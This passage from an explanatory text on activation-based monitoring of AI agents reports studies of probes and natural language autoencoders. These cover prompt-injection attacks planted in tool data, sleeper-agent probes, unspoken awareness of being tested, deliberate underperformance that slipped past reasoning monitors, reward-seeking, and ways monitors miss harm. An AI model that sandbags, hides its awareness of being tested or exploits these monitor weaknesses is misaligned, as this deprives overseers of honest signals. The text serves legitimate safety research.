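Forecasts are limited too, because the agent may not have settled its choice yet. In the chair example, the chance of an unchecked Northgate order was 0.42 after step 2, so even the best yes-or-no forecast at that point would be wrong 42% of the time.

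## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

A monitor can also base its forecast on the model's internal activations. If the purchasing agent runs on an open model, the monitor can read these activations before the agent calls a tool, and they may reveal a leaning that the agent never wrote down.

### From activations to an alarm

At each decision point, an activation monitor runs a probe on the activations for the text so far and raises a flag if the probe's score passes a threshold. The monitor needs little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

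Lead time is the number of steps from a monitor's first flag to the unsafe action. A long lead time is of little use unless the false-alarm rate is also low, because a monitor that flags every run at the first step always has the longest possible lead time.

### Exposure and compliance

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in Northgate's catalogue that tells agents to order at once and skip other suppliers. The purchasing agent is exposed as soon as the instruction enters its context, and complies only if it then places the order without checking other suppliers. An operator who wants to stop bad orders needs to predict compliance, but exposure may be much easier to detect.

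*Exposure Is Not Commitment*, published in October 2026, tested whether probes can distinguish exposure to a planted instruction from compliance with it, which the paper calls "commitment". The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads. Pairing each of 40 office tasks with each of 6 attacker goals gave 240 exposed cases, and the same 40 tasks without an attack made 280 cases in total. In one exposed case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Qwen2.5-7B chose the next tool call in each case. It made the attacker's call in 141 of the exposed cases and behaved safely in the other 99.

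A probe trained in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from all others, flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action. But it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent was exposed to an attack and behaved safely, along with 18 of the 40 runs without an attack. It ranked every exposed run above every unattacked one (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC for predicting which exposed runs would turn unsafe was only 0.672.

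### Why the training comparison decides what a probe learns

This probe averages the activations on each side of its training set and scores a new run by which average is closer. One side held the 141 unsafe runs. The other held 139 runs, of which 99 were exposed and 40 were not. The difference between the two averages therefore has two parts:

μ(unsafe) − μ(rest) = [μ(complied) − μ(resisted)] + 0.29 × [μ(resisted) − μ(unattacked)]

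The first bracket is the difference associated with compliance, and the second is the difference associated with exposure. The factor 0.29 is the share of the second side that had no attack (40 of 139). If exposure changes the activations much more than compliance does, the second term dominates and the probe mostly detects exposure. This is plausible because a planted instruction adds a whole passage of unusual text.

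*Exposure Is Not Commitment* retrained its probes on exposed runs only, because leaving out the unattacked runs removes the second bracket, and repeated the experiment on two other models. The bracketed figures in the last two columns come from a stricter test in which no office task appeared in both training and testing.

| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: compliance | Retrained probe: compliance | Text classifier: compliance |
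|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

With the usual training, Mistral's probe tended to score unattacked runs as riskier than exposed runs that ended safely, while OLMo's detected both exposure and compliance. Unattacked runs made up 11% of the second side for Mistral and 13% for OLMo, so the mix of runs alone doesn't explain the difference. The same training procedure can produce different kinds of monitor, and an operator couldn't tell from a single overall AUROC which kind they had built.

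Part of the improvement came from a better classifier. The retrained figures are for a logistic probe, which learns a weight for each activation, while the figures for the usual training are for the simpler averaging probe. Retraining the averaging probe raised its AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763 on Qwen, but only from 0.785 to 0.792 on OLMo.

The text classifier, which weighted the words and word pairs in the visible prompt, predicted compliance about as well as the probe. Qwen always wrote its most probable next token, so the prompt determined each action. The activations could make the outcome easier to predict, but they contained no information about it that wasn't already in the prompt.

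Qwen was poor at predicting whether it would comply, with an AUROC of 0.615 when asked how likely it was to do so, although its answers about whether an attack was present reached 0.985. An operator who tested such a forecast only by comparing attacked runs with unattacked ones would think it worked well. A larger model might forecast better, but the experiment didn't include one.

The probe predicted compliance about equally well at both checkpoints before the action (0.878 and 0.871). But the runs had only three steps, all checkpoints around a single tool call, so a two-step lead here gives much less warning than a flag at step 4 would give the purchasing agent's operator.

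These results may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* reported that probes could predict when a model would act on a hidden goal, with an AUROC above 0.99. Researchers had trained that goal into the model, so the result did not show whether probes would work on goals that arise naturally. In 2026, Fomin and colleagues found that a probe with a perfect score on constructed examples did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* suggests that the training comparison could cause such a failure, but it did not reanalyze the data from Fomin and colleagues.

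### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so an investigator can look for things nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

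1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h and writes a short explanation z.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make ĥ close to h, and trains the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

The researchers measure success as

share of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

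This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage, so that it would start out writing normal prose. Some early runs without this step drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept improving.

The explanations can still capture something that affects behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation of one activation, converted the original and edited explanations back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much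 more often. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the test less informative. Developers usually detect this suspicion when the model writes it down. In one run of the blackmail scenario described earlier, Opus 4.6 declined to threaten Kyle and did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

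Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They produced explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation referred to a test. In ten evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they applied the method to 50 of the company's own coding sessions. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real traffic from claude.ai.

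Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers checked these figures indirectly, by changing things that should affect the belief. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

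The evidence is better for comparing tests than for establishing any particular percentage. A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is positive, so rare errors can inflate the result. If one explanation in a thousand were a false positive, about 5% of responses would count as aware even if none were. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate of awareness the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

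Some of the positive explanations mentioned only a recognised format, such as that of a SWE-bench task. A model can recognise a benchmark without suspecting that its behaviour is being watched, and even if it does suspect a test, it may not act differently. Showing that the suspicion changed an action requires an intervention, as in the odd-number experiment.

### When the explanations make things up

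NLA explanations often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check statements about the text the model had read, and they found that a substantial share were wrong. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and confirm what they find by other means.

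*Exposure Is Not Commitment* found the same problem in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In the cases about the yoga class, explanations mentioned trades, harvesting errors and a savings balance, none of which appeared in the task or the planted text. A keyword search classified the sampled explanations of both unsafe runs as harmless. Classifiers trained on the explanations predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.853 for a probe on the activations. Using three explanations per activation raised the classifiers' AUROC to 0.704, so random variation between samples caused some of the gap.

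Training for reconstruction doesn't necessarily remove the false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that two explanations can earn the same reward even if they fit quite different ranges of activations, as long as the averages match. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for how well it predicts the whole range. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the explanations informative while limiting the growth of confabulation. In the Claude models, by contrast, the rate of false statements had stayed roughly flat during training.

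Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on tasks such as identifying whether a hint had misled a model and catching a silent fabrication. They reduced false claims and improved the results with changes that included using activations from several layers and positions. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell as training continued, so developers can't assume that a better reconstruction score makes an NLA more useful to investigators.

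Even a true explanation may leave out why the model acted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the explanation only has to identify an activation. An explanation that mentioned chairs, Northgate and delivery dates might be enough to reconstruct one of the purchasing agent's activations, yet omit that the agent chose Northgate because it was first on the list.

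NLAs are also too slow to monitor an agent continuously. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are better suited to examining selected moments after someone has noticed a problem.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, and AI companies have begun to use them, mainly to catch users who ask for harmful help. Google's research on detecting requests for cyberattacks led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Some designs average over the whole text, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the score. Basing the score on the highest-scoring tokens or short windows instead helped.

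Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results. The probe cleared requests with very low scores and flagged those with very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. The combination did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a related design at Anthropic, in which a first monitor that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate monitor. The paper also reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved detection. *Rogue AI Agents*, a post from August 2026, says that OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token a model generates and escalate suspicious cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models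 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that these classifiers work alongside automated investigators. Developers who host their own models can use software such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which runs probes during generation and lets the probes stop it, but the developers have to supply the trained probes.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on agents in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, at every token and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from agent runs and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless runs in a validation set.

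On new runs, the probe found 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a text monitor built on Kimi K3 found 72.7%. The probe also did better when the two had equal false-alarm rates. Its advantage almost disappeared when the monitors only had to tell whether a run contained any harm: the probe scored 94.1% and Kimi scored 92.6%. The probe therefore helped mainly with locating the harm. It first raised an alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of the harmful runs, after that passage in 28%, and not at all in the remaining 6%.

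The labels determined what this probe learned, much as the choice of comparison did for Qwen. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with only one label per run, they were slightly better at recognising harmful runs but much worse at locating the harm within them.

Text monitors did better in some other tests. They detected more of the isolated harmful requests when few false alarms were allowed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with at most 0.09% for the text monitors, which scored each session as a whole. But the probe needed much less computation. Running on an extra graphics processor, it reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

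These systems mostly look for harmful requests and for responses that help with them. A user who asks for malware usually leaves plenty of evidence in the conversation, but an agent that chooses a harmful action on its own may leave less. Alfano and colleagues list models that deliberately evade a probe as an open question.

### When activations add something

Activations are most useful when the text is missing or has become less informative. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that its results on written reasoning show the importance of auditing methods that examine more than that reasoning. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors of its reasoning catching it. A probe of its activations might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, the UK's AI Security Institute built probes for deliberate underperformance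 that did well at first but got worse on larger models and harder tasks.

Activations may also help when an operator removes sensitive text from the logs, since a probe can run before the removal and store only its score. This doesn't help customers of closed models, who most often lack the text, because they can't read the activations either.

Another possible advantage is that activations stay informative when conditions change. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* tested its monitors on four other styles of attack and on a set of travel tasks. The averaging probe did better than the text classifier on the travel tasks (0.837 against 0.717) and slightly worse on the new attacks (0.756 against 0.794). With all 300 cases pooled, the two were nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.723. The logistic probe, which did best on the original tasks, fell to 0.529. Only 48 of the 300 cases were unsafe, so the test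 can't rule out a modest advantage for either the averaging probe or the text classifier.

False alarms are a more serious obstacle. To catch 90% of the unsafe runs, the logistic probe for Qwen also had to flag 34% of the exposed runs that ended safely. Its false-alarm rate on runs without an attack is unknown. Qwen complied with 59% of the attacks, but newer models resist far more, and Astra withstood 99.79% in OpenAI's automated tests. If a probe for Astra had the same error rates as Qwen's, 10,000 attacks would produce about 19 correct flags and more than 3,400 false ones.

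The probes that predicted compliance were also tested only on models with about 7 billion parameters, on one benchmark, and against attackers who were not trying to evade a probe. The results on Beam show that probes can work in a much larger model, but for a different task.

The first difficulty in building a probe for the purchasing agent's two-supplier rule would be finding many runs in which the agent broke the rule and many in which it followed the rule under similar conditions. Counting the opened catalogues in the search log requires no such examples.
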